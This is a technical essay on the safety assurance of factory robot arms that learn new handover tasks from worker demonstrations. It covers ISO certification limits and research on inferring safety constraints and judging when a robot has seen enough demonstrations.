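# Assuring robots that learn new behaviour at runtime: verification of learning from demonstration in human-robot teams

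## Robots taught by the people they work with

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods that let a robot learn a task from examples a person shows it, instead of from a program an engineer writes. The field, which also goes by names such as programming by demonstration and learning by showing, was already more than thirty years old when Chernova and Thomaz (2014) surveyed it in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*. It appeals to factories because the person who knows the job can teach it to the robot. But it creates a problem for whoever is responsible for safety, because safety certification assesses a robot whose tasks are known before it enters service, and any task taught later has not been assessed.

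In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a robot arm on an assembly bench picks plastic housings from a tray and hands them to a worker standing within its reach. Before the arm entered service, a safety assessor approved it for this task because the housings are light and have round edges, and the worst plausible accident is a knock on the knuckles. Some months later the product changes, and the worker needs metal brackets, each with a cut edge sharp enough to open skin. She teaches the arm the new handover by guiding it through the motion five times, holding its wrist with one hand and taking the bracket with the other. Each time, she happens to turn the bracket's blunt side towards herself. The arm then starts handing over brackets without her guidance. The bench, arm and gripper are unchanged, and no assessor has examined the new task.

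### From five examples to a skill

Chernova and Thomaz describe a pipeline in which a teacher gives demonstrations and the learner derives a policy from them. A policy is a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next, and further teaching can refine it. A policy for one task, such as handing over a bracket, is called a skill. Generalisation is the hard part, because no teacher can demonstrate the right behaviour for every situation. The robot will still move its arm if the tray is ten centimetres further left than in any demonstration, so the policy has to produce sensible behaviour there too.

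People can demonstrate a task to a robot in several ways. The worker in the example uses hand-guiding, as did BMW and the Swiss start-up mimic robotics in a recent trial. An operator guides the robot through the motions while cameras record the scene and the system logs the movements (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?*, 2026). Because the robot and the parts must be available during hand-guiding, it accounts for a significant share of the cost of each new operation.

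Remote control is the usual alternative. At the launch of the UR AI Trainer in March 2026, the robot-arm maker Universal Robots had visitors move two "leader" arms while two "follower" arms copied the motion to package a smartphone. The visitors felt the forces in their hands. According to The Next Web's *Universal Robots and Scale AI launch the UR AI Trainer* (2026), the system records force, motion and vision on the same arms that customers use in production.

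A robot can also learn by watching people. Researchers at the Swiss technical university EPFL used motion capture to record people placing, pushing and throwing objects, then converted the recordings into general movement strategies. EPFL's *How to teach the same skill to different robots* (2026) reports that three different commercial robots then reproduced the sequence, each within its own joint limits. With this method the teacher doesn't have to touch the robot's arm, but the movements must be translated from a human body to a mechanical one.

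What a recording contains is often less than one would guess. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, a study from Imperial College London, define a demonstration as a sequence

$$\tau = \{(o_i, e_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

sampled thirty times a second. Here $o_i$ is a colour-and-depth image from a camera on the robot's head, and $e_i$ holds the position and orientation of the gripper and whether it is open or closed. A short text description goes with each sequence. If one bracket handover takes ten seconds, the five demonstrations come to 1,500 such pairs. The Imperial software then cuts every image down to the object that the robot is to handle. A worker's hand beside the bracket would disappear along with the background.

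Turning such records into a policy can go three ways, according to a division that Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, take from an earlier survey. The most direct is to learn the mapping from state to action itself. Behavioural cloning, the common form of this today, trains a neural network $\pi_\theta$ to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible:

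$$\max_\theta \sum_{(o,a,l)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, l)$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $o$ the observation, $a$ the action that followed and $l$ the task description. Nothing in that sum stands for the reason behind an action. If the blunt side always faced the worker, the network may reproduce this or may not, depending on what else varied.

In another family of methods, the robot learns a model of how the world responds to its actions and a reward function that scores the results, then looks for a policy that collects a high total reward. Reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves through trial and feedback, is the familiar example. Eder and colleagues point out that such a learner has to perform undesirable actions as well as desirable ones to tell them apart. At the bench, an undesirable action could be swinging a sharp bracket the wrong way next to someone's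 hand.

The remaining family of methods uses planning. It represents each action by its preconditions and postconditions. For example, "grasp" requires an open gripper at the bracket and leaves the bracket held, and "present" requires a held bracket and leaves it in front of the worker. A planner then chains actions until the goal condition is true. A person can read such a plan, but it is only as good as the conditions that a person or an algorithm included.

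### What changes inside the robot

Learning at runtime means acquiring or changing a skill after the robot has entered service. People use the phrase for quite different changes inside the robot, and the type of change determines what happens to the skill the assessor approved.

In the mildest case, the robot adds a small new model for the new skill only. *SymSkill* (Shao, Zheng and colleagues, University of Pennsylvania, 2025) fits a separate motion model for each action from as few as five demonstrations per task, and a planner then puts the actions in order. The software that moves housings does not change, so the assessor's conclusions about housings should still hold as long as the robot selects the right skill for the part in front of it.

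More behaviours need retesting when one large network drives every task and the new lesson means retraining it. The UR AI Trainer collects data for such networks, called vision-language-action models because they turn images and a written instruction into movement. A change to the shared weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, can alter any behaviour that depends on them. Piacente (2026) notes in *Robots aprenden nuevas habilidades viendo un solo vídeo de 30 segundos* that such task-specific tuning can take hours and can make the robot lose part of what it already knew. So after the bracket lesson, someone would also have to retest the housing handover, even though nobody meant to change it.

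The newest approach supplies the demonstration as an input while the robot works, without changing the model's weights. Piacente describes one such system, HOST, from Beijing Institute of Technology, Tsinghua University and the firm X Square Robot. Given a single video, about thirty seconds long, of a person doing the task, HOST estimates how far the robot has got and finds the matching segment of the video. It then predicts the images the robot's cameras should record next and converts that prediction into actions. Across fifty tasks absent from its training data, with twenty attempts at each, it succeeded 62% of the time on average. TecnoAndroid's *GEN-1.5, il robot impara un compito in pochi secondi guardando* relays a stronger-sounding claim from the company Generalist AI, that its model GEN-1.5 learns new tasks from one demonstration of three to twelve seconds without changing any parameters.

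This case poses a distinct problem for an assessor. Suppose the factory has a sensible rule that any change to the robot's trained model requires a new safety review. If the weights are fixed, teaching the robot never triggers a review. The model is identical before and after the bracket lesson, even though the arm now carries blades.

### What "safe" would have to mean at the bench

A specification is a precise statement of what behaviour is allowed or required. For the bracket, it might require that the cut edge never come within ten centimetres (an illustrative figure) of the worker's hand while the arm is moving. Verification means showing that the system meets the specification, and validation means showing that the system and the specification do what people need in the real setting. The skill could pass verification but fail validation if, for instance, the worker habitually reaches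 in early or the bracket has a second sharp edge that the specification leaves out.

The ten-centimetre rule is a safety property, meaning that something bad must never happen, and a few seconds of recorded motion can prove a violation. "The worker eventually gets her bracket" is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. No finite recording can refute it, since the arm might still deliver the bracket later. The two properties are in tension, because an arm that never moves satisfies the ten-centimetre rule but never delivers the bracket. Engineers often add a deadline, such as twenty seconds, which turns the liveness property into a safety property that a recording can refute.

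The success rate in almost every robotics paper measures whether the robot finished the task, not whether it endangered anyone. A robot may carry a bracket's edge past a worker's wrist and still succeed, or it may fail harmlessly, with the bracket back in the tray.

Assurance is justified confidence, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Eder and colleagues stress that it has both a subjective and an objective side, because people may not use a flawless robot if they have no grounds to believe it is flawless. Certification is a formal judgement that deploying a given system in a given context poses no unacceptable risk. The assessor made such a judgement about housings, and the bracket changed the context even though the robot's hardware stayed the same.

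### The question as Eder, Harper and Leonards put it

The question of how to assure a robot that learns from its human co-worker goes back at least to that 2014 paper, written by a computer scientist, a safety engineer and an experimental psychologist. Under the guidance then in preparation for collaborative robots, tasks were expected to be fully defined before deployment. When a robot is taught on the spot, the operator has to identify and define the task and train the robot in it, yet the operator is also the person the assessment should protect. The paper therefore calls for assurance of each newly learned task and of the learning process.

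The second demand is easy to accept and then forget. While the worker guides the arm through the third demonstration, a sharp bracket is already moving between her hands, and there is no finished skill yet to assess.

A safe demonstration does not guarantee that the learned motion is safe. Eder and colleagues cite an older experiment in which a robot learned from a person to swing up a pendulum. The robot achieved the goal, but its hand moved quite differently from the human hand because its grip and build were different. They concluded that the safety assessment may need to be repeated for the learned motion even if the demonstration was faultless. Hand-guiding reduces this difference, since the worker moves the robot's own joints, but the policy still has to depart from the recorded motion whenever the tray does.

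They proposed building safety into the learning algorithm. A planner could search only for policies that accomplish the task and satisfy stated safety constraints, and a reinforcement learner could favour actions known to be safe while it explores. They conceded that constraints make learning harder. They also wanted to move part of the assurance to runtime, and borrowed the computer scientist John Rushby's idea of just-in-time certification, in which automatic checks complete at runtime what assessors cannot finish at design time. A monitor has an advantage over an assessor because it has to check only the behaviour the robot is adopting now, not the enormous number it might have adopted.

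Both proposals depend on someone having written the safety requirements in a form that a machine can check. Some requirements, such as a speed limit near a person, would still apply after the switch from housings to brackets. But "keep the blunt side towards the worker" would not be on the list, because it is meaningless for a plastic housing. The paper contains no implementation or experiment, and by its own account it raises more questions than it answers.

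### From prospect to product

In 2014 this could still be treated as a problem for later. By Dreczkowski and colleagues' count, methods of the following decade typically needed 175 to 250 demonstrations per task, more than a worker will provide between two shifts. Their method, MT3, needs one. It stores the demonstrations and, when given a task, retrieves the one whose object best matches the object in view. The arm moves its gripper to the corresponding starting position and replays the recorded gripper velocities. A new task requires only a new recording, with no retraining.

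The team taught one robot 1,000 everyday tasks in 17 hours, using one demonstration per task, or about a minute each. In 2,200 test runs, the robot succeeded in 78.25% of attempts at those tasks and in 68% of attempts at another hundred tasks with objects new to it. In a separate comparison, the team's method, MT3, outperformed every rival method when given three demonstrations per task, even those given fifty. Behavioural cloning improved more as the number of demonstrations grew, so MT3's advantage applies when examples are few, as they are at the bench.

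MT3 has some advantages for an assessor. A user can inspect which demonstration it has selected and how it has aligned the object, and can stop the arm before it moves. During the replay, the gripper follows a path that a person demonstrated.

Once the replay begins, the policy cannot detect an error or correct its course. Nothing blocked the demonstrated motion in the trials, but Dreczkowski and colleagues expect that the replay would ignore an obstacle and probably hit it. In a shared workspace, that obstacle could be a worker's hand. The software that estimates an object's position also relies mostly on overall shape and sometimes misses small features. With a kettle, it could miss the spout and get the orientation wrong by 180 degrees. The cut edge of a bracket may be a similarly small feature. The same error would then make the robot present the sharp side to the worker, even though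 it was copying a demonstration in which she had turned that side away.

SymSkill also needs little demonstration data, though it uses a different method. In simulation it completed twelve single-step tasks with 85% success. On a real arm it learned eleven actions from five minutes of unstructured demonstration and combined them into sequences of twelve steps. Shao and colleagues assume that a perception system tracks the position and type of every object that matters to the task, which is much easier for cabinet doors than for a co-worker's fingers.

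Firms now sell robots that workers can teach, and most of the public information about their results comes from the firms themselves. Reimagine Robotics, a start-up with offices in London and Sydney, says workers can show its robot a task, watch it try and correct it on the spot. It also says that, in a project to take apart old hard drives, it cut the time to prototype and test a new behaviour from about a day to about ten minutes (The Robot Report, *Reimagine Robotics emerges from stealth with robots that 'learn on the job'*, 2026). Mbodi AI says its product lets robots learn new skills in minutes from speech and quick demonstrations, and that it is rolling the product out with the robot maker ABB. The Indian start-up Mowito raised three million dollars in July 2026 to teach factory arms by demonstration. Nakamura (2026), in *工場ロボットは「見て覚える」ようになるのか、進化するロボットの学び*, includes keeping a safe distance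 from people in the tacit knowledge such a robot would have to learn, and thinks this will take safety design as well as a better model.

According to Innovation Post's *Novares testa l'umanoide Unitree in fabbrica*, a humanoid robot at the Spanish plant of Novares, a French maker of plastic car components, learned a task from twelve demonstrations in eleven minutes. It then ran by itself for an hour and completed 200 cycles. In another working factory, BMW and mimic robotics tested a robot on a harder task, fitting soft foam covers into a narrow row. After training on industrial video and then two hours of guided demonstrations, the robot completed the final stage in 31 of 40 trials.

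NHPR's *'Self-aware' robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans* (2026) reports that Sthithpragya Gupta, one of the EPFL researchers, has called for regulation soon on "who operates a robot and how". In some workplaces, the operator already decides what the robot can do. Reimagine Robotics trained robots at a made-to-order plastics business to tend 3D printers overnight, and the customer's own staff then used the platform to automate washing, curing and drying. The Robot Report does not mention who, if anyone, assessed the stages the staff added. Tending printers at night presumably keeps most people out of the robot's way, but a handover requires someone to be there to take the part.

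## Why safety certification assumes a finished robot

An industrial arm on its own is an incomplete machine, so nobody can approve it for work beside people until it has a gripper, a workplace and a job. For this reason, ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts. Part 1 covers the arm and its controller. According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), it includes the means to teach or program the arm but leaves out the gripper. Part 2 covers the whole installation and is mostly written for the integrator, the firm that assembles the arm, gripper, fixtures and program for a particular job. New editions of both parts appeared in February 2025. They took nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

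ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) does not cover robots that serve the public. According to Eder and colleagues, a separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots such as mobile servants and machines that physically assist people. The bracket arm stands in a factory where everyone within reach is a working adult, so ISO 10218 applies to it.

### Approving an arm to hand over housings

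For a long time, an assessor could largely ignore what a robot was doing because factories kept people away from it. Eder and colleagues point out that showing that this isolation works is usually much easier than showing that the robot is safe. Once the fence is removed, the assessor has to consider details of the task that made no difference behind it, such as whether the robot is handling a sharp bracket or a plastic housing.

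The integrator then follows the general method for machine risk assessment in another standard, ISO 12100. For the housings, the integrator would first write down the limits of the use: which parts the arm handles, in what space, at what speed, and who is within reach. The integrator would then list the hazards. The arm might strike the worker's hand, trap a finger against the bench or drop a housing. The integrator would estimate the risk of each hazard from how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A knock from a light housing may happen often but do little harm, while a trapped finger is rarer and more serious.

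Where a risk is too high, the integrator adds protective measures. The best measure is to design the hazard out. If that isn't possible, the integrator installs a guard or an automatic safety function such as a protective stop, and relies on warnings and instructions only for whatever risk is left. Designing the hazard out can include changing the workpiece. Eder and colleagues report that the guidance for shared workspaces, then in draft, included redesigning parts to be smooth and light, as the housings already are.

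Finally, somebody has to check on the real bench that the measures work. Part 2 of the ISO standard has a separate clause on verification and validation, and an annex of about 35 pages on how to do it. The checks also cover the settings of the safety functions, which the integrator chose for this particular job. In the bracket example, the assessor's approval rests on all of this work, which was done only for housings.

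### Why the 2025 edition has no collaborative robots

Manufacturers and journalists use "collaborative robots" to mean arms built to work near people. ISO deliberately left the term out of the 2025 edition of Part 2. By its account, only an application can be verified and validated as collaborative. The new edition includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for collaborative robots, but applies them to collaborative applications. Ferraro and colleagues describe such an application as one where the robot and operator both carry out a task in the same safeguarded space for some part of the sequence.

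An application here includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the machinery, because two jobs of the same kind can carry different risks. In ISO's example, one robot handles a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, and another handles a large but harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues.

The bracket lesson changed both the workpiece and the task program, so under ISO's definition the arm is performing a different application from the one the assessor approved.

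Using a weaker robot does not solve this problem. The 2025 edition of Part 1 introduces a category of weak, slow robots called Class I. Their moving parts weigh at most ten kilograms, and they can move at no more than 250 millimetres per second and press with no more than 50 newtons. Ferraro and colleagues use half a square centimetre as the smallest contact area in their calculation. Over that area, 50 newtons produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre, which they place below the onset of pain. A robot that applies the same force through a cut edge two centimetres long and a tenth of a millimetre wide is still in Class I, although the pressure is twenty-five times higher.

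### The conflict as an argument

Eder and colleagues noticed the conflict while ISO/TS 15066 was still a draft. Their reasoning can go into five lines:

1. An approval covers a given system in a given use.
2. To give it, an assessor needs the task, tools, software and workspace in final form.
3. The assessment supposes that people can foresee the hazards.
4. A skill taught in service fixes the task only after the approval.
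5. So the approval does not cover the new skill.

The 2025 text makes it hard to dispute that an approval covers a particular use. If no one can validate a collaborative robot, the arm has no general approval that could extend to the bracket handover.

Requiring everything in final form is too strict, because an assessor can manage without a finished task if the limits are definite. ISO (2021), a technical report on machine learning in machinery, works through the example of a driverless factory truck that plans its own routes. Since the truck has no final route, the manufacturer specifies a boundary within which the route and speed may vary, and the assessment covers whatever the truck does inside it.

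The integrator could, in principle, have asked for approval to hand over any part lighter than 500 grams, which would have covered the bracket from the start. But the assessor would then have had to consider the most dangerous part under 500 grams, which may well be a blade, and the factory would have had to protect its workers from blades even while they were handling plastic housings.

Some hazards are also easier to foresee than others. Part 2 covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and ISO acknowledges that it cannot list every significant hazard for so many kinds of application. An experienced integrator could easily foresee that a product change would one day bring a sharp part to the bench. Foreseeing where the arm will point the sharp edge is much harder, because that depends on five demonstrations the worker has not yet given and on how the learning algorithm generalises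 from them.

The bracket lesson defines the task after the approval, but not every lesson does. If the worker re-teaches the housing handover because someone moved the tray, the parts and purpose are still the ones the assessor considered. The new motion needs a check, but the original approval may well still apply.

The narrower conclusion is therefore that an approval does not cover a taught skill that goes outside the limits the assessor accepted. The bracket skill goes outside them because the bracket has a cut edge. The skill is not necessarily dangerous, and the worker may have taught an excellent handover, but nobody has grounds for saying so yet.

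### Factories have always reprogrammed their robots

A production engineer might find this concern exaggerated, since industrial robots are designed to be reprogrammed. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" and traces the idea to a patent that the American engineer George Devol filed in 1954 for a machine that could store commands and move parts. Users have been giving robots new jobs ever since, and a responsible factory repeats the risk assessment each time. On this view, someone should have called the assessor about the bracket, and no new theory of assurance is needed.

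Reassessing each new skill is probably the right answer for a factory that teaches its arm two skills a year. It becomes less practical as teaching gets easier, partly because of the time it takes. If reassessing one task took one working day, which is likely optimistic, the thousand tasks that MT3 learned in less than a day would occupy one assessor for about four years. No factory needs a thousand new skills in a day, but even one a day would be a full-time job for the assessor.

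Who makes the change also matters. Eder and colleagues describe ISO/TS 15066 as relying on experts to identify the hazards and assess the risks of each shared task. An integrator who reprograms the arm either has that expertise or knows whom to ask. The worker is an expert in assembling the product and can teach the robot without any other expertise, so a specialist no longer reviews the new task.

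An assessor also needs something to inspect. A conventional program for the bracket might list positions, speeds and gripper commands, from which a competent reader could work out which way the edge faces at each stop. A trained network has no comparable list. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024) describes this problem as a missing specification. The document is India's word-for-word adoption of a 2024 ISO/IEC technical report on using AI where safety depends on control systems. The choice of training data takes the place of written requirements, so an assessor cannot trace a piece of behaviour to an individual statement. Adding examples to address one risk may also interfere with how earlier examples addressed another.

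How much this matters depends on the learning method. An assessor can at least partly read MT3's recordings or SymSkill's separate actions. The comparison with ordinary reprogramming is fairly good for such skills, but poor for a large network that the factory has retrained overnight.

Even a conscientious factory may not realise that it should call the assessor. Ferraro and colleagues note that the new Part 1 requires the arm's manufacturer to say which tests to repeat after a change of components, or an addition of hardware or software, that can affect the safety-related functions. The bracket lesson affects none of these functions. The protective stop and speed limit still work, so a factory that relied only on this list would not call the assessor. European law has its own test for when a changed machine needs a new assessment.

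### Approving only the safety functions

Another objection accepts the whole argument and denies that it matters. The software that directs the task was never what kept the worker safe. That was the job of the safety functions, which engineers build to a far higher standard. One way for the safety functions of a stronger, Class II arm to qualify, according to Ferraro and colleagues, involves a probability of dangerous failure below

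$$4.43 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour,}$$

or about one failure in 2.3 million hours. Nobody expects this of an ordinary task program, let alone of a learned skill that drops the part one time in five. So the factory should have the stop and the limits approved once, and let the worker teach whatever she likes inside them.

ISO's 2021 report describes a case where this proposal clearly works. A laser cutting machine lifts freshly cut parts out of a metal sheet using 180 pins and more than 2,500 suction cups. When a part sticks, the machine tries again in a different way, and other machines of the same type learn from the results how to remove a similar part on the first try. These machines learn continuously in service, and ISO sees no need for additional safety measures. Guards keep people away from the cutting table, so the machine's learned choice of pins doesn't affect their safety.

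The driverless truck is a harder case, because people may be anywhere along its route. ISO's solution relies on a speed cap and on sensors that detect people and slow, stop or redirect the truck. From cases like these, ISO concludes that ordinary risk assessment can fully address the risks of machine learning if the manufacturer has specified the intended use and its limits. The report does not apply to machines whose learning is designed to take them beyond specified limits.

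The problem comes from how a safety function is defined. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the original of the Indian edition, defines it as a function that achieves or maintains a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. An integrator therefore has to work out the hazardous events from the task before choosing the safety functions. This causes no problem for the truck, because ISO estimated only the risk of collision, and a truck that discovers a new route can still hurt a bystander in much the same way as before, by running into them.

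A bracket can cut someone while the robot's arm is standing still. This can happen if the robot holds out the bracket with its edge towards a worker and she grasps it the way she has grasped many housings before. A protective stop would work correctly but leave the edge where it was. The safety functions have not failed, since nobody selected them to prevent this event.

So the objection succeeds if one fixed set of limits covers every task that anyone might teach. The factory could try to set such limits by treating every part as a blade. The arm would then put each part on a tray and withdraw before the worker could reach it. That may be sensible at many benches, but it is no longer a handover. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes a general version of this problem, in which simple limits constrain a learned component so tightly that it ends up reproducing the limiter's behaviour.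 It also mentions that automatic supervision may not be feasible at all for machine-learning systems that have learned new behaviours.

A more promising option is to restrict the parts. If only light parts with rounded edges come to the bench, the worker can teach any number of handovers and the original hazard list stays roughly right. But this depends on the people who stock the tray following the restriction. A speed monitor does not distinguish a housing from a bracket, and separation distances and contact-force limits stay the same unless someone resets them for the new part.

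### What the guidance on AI says about learning in service

ISO and IEC say that mature standards for functional safety, the discipline concerned with protective control systems, do not cover AI, and that some forbid it. They also warn that if a model keeps improving in service, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested, which undermines the verification and validation.

Their report offers an example of a classification that bears directly on the bracket. It sorts uses of AI by how close they come to a safety function, and notes for each whether the system may learn after development has ended. The levels, with the subdivisions of A and B left out, are these:

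| Usage level | Role of the AI | When it may learn |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety-related system | During development only |
| B | A tool for developing the safety-related system | During development only |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | During development only |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and behaviour control | In service as well |

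The bracket policy is not part of any safety function, so it belongs at either level C or level D, and the level determines whether the arm may learn at runtime. The example given for level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system, which is how often the system has to act. The bracket policy could easily do that. If the learned motion passes closer to the worker's hand than the old one, the protective stop will trigger more often, and it could fail each time. On this reading, the policy belongs at level C and the arm should not learn at the bench.

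To claim level D, the factory would need to show that no lesson could affect the safety functions, even indirectly. It could plausibly show this for the laser cutter behind its guards, but doing so looks very difficult for an arm that hands objects to a person.

The restriction may also apply to a model that picks up a skill from a video without any change to its weights. It covers "teaching or learning", and showing a robot a new task while it is in service seems to count as teaching.

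Nemko, a certification company, describes the document as informative guidance without mandatory requirements, and the table is explicitly an example. The document also covers only AI in protective functions and provides no method for AI that makes a machine inherently safer. Yet if the arm has learned to present the blunt side of the bracket, and that habit protects the worker, then a learned behaviour is arguably making the machine inherently safer. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a comment on the document, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications.

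The successor, a series of technical specifications numbered ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in preparation in 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists the first part, which is to contain requirements, as a project begun in February 2025 (*Artificial intelligence*). The comment period on the committee draft of the third part, which is to give examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*). The planned scope includes the arrangement at the bench, where conventional safety functions surround a system that uses AI. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope has not changed from the original document. According to DIN, the requirements are to be used with the applicable functional-safety standards, so an integrator who adopts them will still have to start from a list of hazards.

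## What a demonstration specifies and what it leaves open

Verifying the bracket skill requires a specification to compare it with, and the factory has none for brackets. It has recordings of five handovers that went well. Each shows one acceptable way to do the job but doesn't mark which parts mattered. In all five, the cut edge pointed away from the worker. It may also have pointed towards the window each time, if she always stood on the same side of the bench.

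These recordings are consistent with both "keep the edge away from the nearest person" and "keep the edge towards the window". The two rules produce the same motion as long as the teacher stands where she stood while teaching. When a colleague works from the other side of the bench, a robot following the window rule points the blade at him.

If the worker had turned each bracket at random, the blunt side would have faced her all five times only once in 32 tries, so chance is a poor explanation. But she may have had a reason unrelated to safety. Perhaps the screw holes are at the blunt end and she needs them facing her for the next step. If the next model of bracket had its holes at the sharp end, a robot that had learned this reason would hand it to her sharp end first.

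The speed of a handover is ambiguous. Eder and colleagues point out that a person who passes an object slowly may be warning the recipient to be careful, or may be reluctant to let go. Similarly, a worker who guides the arm slowly may be wary of the blade, or may just find the arm heavy.

### Inferring the rule from safe examples

The worker can't reasonably settle the matter by demonstrating a bad handover, since that would mean guiding a blade into her own hand. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, found a way to derive forbidden motions from safe examples alone. They assume that the demonstrator is minimising a known cost, such as path length, while obeying a constraint that the robot doesn't know. If a cheaper motion was physically possible and the demonstrator didn't use it, that motion must break the constraint somewhere. For a demonstration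 $\xi^*$ with cost $c(\xi^*)$, the unsafe motions are

$$\{\xi : c(\xi) < c(\xi^*) \text{ and } \xi \text{ obeys every known constraint}\}.$$

An algorithm samples many of these more efficient motions, then divides the space into cells and searches for ways to label each cell safe or forbidden. Every cell on a demonstrated path must be safe, and every more efficient path must cross at least one forbidden cell.

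The team tried this on a grid of five by five cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. At the start, about 33.6 million labellings were possible. Each demonstration eliminated some of them:

| Demonstrations | Labellings left, using safe paths only | Labellings left, using inferred unsafe paths too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The inferred unsafe paths rule out many candidates, but three remain. No further demonstration could distinguish between them, because every more efficient path through one of the two doubtful cells also passes through the other.

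At the bench, the robot could learn nothing about the edge from path length, because the bracket can turn without the path getting longer. The measure of effort would have to include rotation. The worker's turn of the wrist would then count as evidence, because she could have avoided the extra effort. The robot still couldn't tell whether she turned the bracket for her fingers or for the screw holes.

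Someone also has to give the algorithm the right quantity to examine. In another of the 2018 experiments, a simulated vehicle had to avoid steep ground, and the algorithm recovered the exact slope limit from a single demonstration. It could do so because the researchers had told it to examine slope. If nobody supplies "direction of the cut edge relative to the nearest person", the algorithm won't learn a rule about it from any number of handovers.

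Another limit, shown by Chou and colleagues, is that the method can prove at most an outer shell of a forbidden region to be forbidden. The shell is at most as thick as the distance the system can move in one time step, which is about eight millimetres for an arm that moves at 250 millimetres per second and records thirty times a second. A complete shell would be enough, since the arm can't reach the inside without crossing it, but the provable part usually has gaps. For instance, when the cost is path length, the algorithm learns nothing from a straight stretch of a demonstration, because no shorter path exists.

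Real people also make detours for no reason, and the algorithm may mistake a clumsy detour for an attempt to avoid danger. When the team recorded people steering a simulated car, it counted a path as certainly unsafe only if it beat the human's by more than 10% on the measure being optimised. The reconstruction error was still the highest of any experiment.

A later version, described in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019), replaces the grid with continuous shapes and can check whether any single state is safe. A solver searches for a constraint that agrees with all the data, first assuming that the state is safe and then assuming that it is unsafe. If only the first search succeeds, the state is guaranteed safe; if only the second succeeds, it is guaranteed unsafe; if both succeed, the answer is "unsure". The paper's motivating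 example, an arm that has to carry a cup of coffee without spilling it, is similar to the bracket example because the constraint concerns how the gripper holds the object.

These guarantees depend on knowing how complicated the forbidden region could be. The algorithm builds the region from simple boxes, and an engineer cannot deduce from demonstrations alone how many boxes are enough, because the demonstrations may never have reached part of the constraint. If the bracket has a second sharp edge that never came near the worker during teaching, the simplest region that fits the data leaves that edge out. The engineer can guard against this by allowing for many more boxes than seem necessary, but the algorithm may then be able to guarantee only a very small region as safe.

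*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) relaxes the assumption that the demonstrator's cost function is known exactly. In one test, which resembles the bench, an arm serving drinks learns from demonstrations how to hold its gripper and how far to stay from people.

A cautious robot could obey every constraint that the demonstrations allow for. At the bench it would keep the edge away from people and also towards the window, which is impossible when somebody stands in front of the window. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, report that this happens in most realistic settings: so many constraints remain possible that no motion satisfies them all. They therefore assign a probability to each remaining constraint and plan a motion that satisfies

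$$\Pr(\text{motion is safe}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

When the robot learns more about the real constraint during the motion, it updates the probabilities and plans again. This is sensible if violating the constraint means brushing against a cupboard, but less so if it means cutting someone. The probabilities also depend on what the engineer considered likely before the first demonstration, so a figure of 99% is only as reliable as that judgement.

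### When has the robot seen enough?

Other researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot infers the reward function that the teacher is presumably trying to maximise. This has the same ambiguity, since infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) ask how badly the robot's policy could do across all the reward functions that are plausible given the demonstrations, rather than trying to find the right one.

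They start from a model of an imperfect teacher. If $R$ is the reward function and $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total reward that follows from action $a$ in state $s$ when every later action is the best one, the teacher chooses $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_R(s,b)}}.$$

A large $\beta$ means the teacher rarely makes mistakes. By Bayes' rule, a reward function becomes more plausible when it makes the demonstrated actions more probable. The algorithm draws many plausible reward functions and calculates how much reward the robot's policy would lose under each one, compared with the best policy. It then reports a high value from these losses, such as the loss that 95% of the draws don't exceed, with an allowance for the limited number of draws.

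On simulated navigation tasks, Brown and Niekum used one demonstration to obtain a bound that an older method would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match. The new bound was correct in 98% of trials, while the older one was always correct because it allows for reward functions that the demonstrations make very unlikely.

In their driving experiment, they gave the algorithm one demonstration of collision-free driving and three policies to rank. One policy drove safely but preferred the right-hand lane, another stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and a third tried to hit them. Simply comparing how often each policy was in each situation ranked the safe driver last, because its lane choice differed most from the demonstration. The new bound ranked all three correctly. The same kind of simple comparison could misjudge a bracket skill that matches the worker's path, speed and timing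 almost perfectly and differs only in where the edge points.

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the bound into a rule for when to stop teaching. They measure regret on a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is a policy that acts at random. The robot declares the demonstrations $D$ sufficient when

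$$P(\text{regret} \le \varepsilon \mid D) \ge \alpha,$$

for instance when it is 95% confident that its regret is at most 0.1. In a simulated grid of 25 squares, the bound fell close to zero after five or six demonstrations. Older bounds would have required between about 65,000 and 3.7 million, depending on the method and the threshold.

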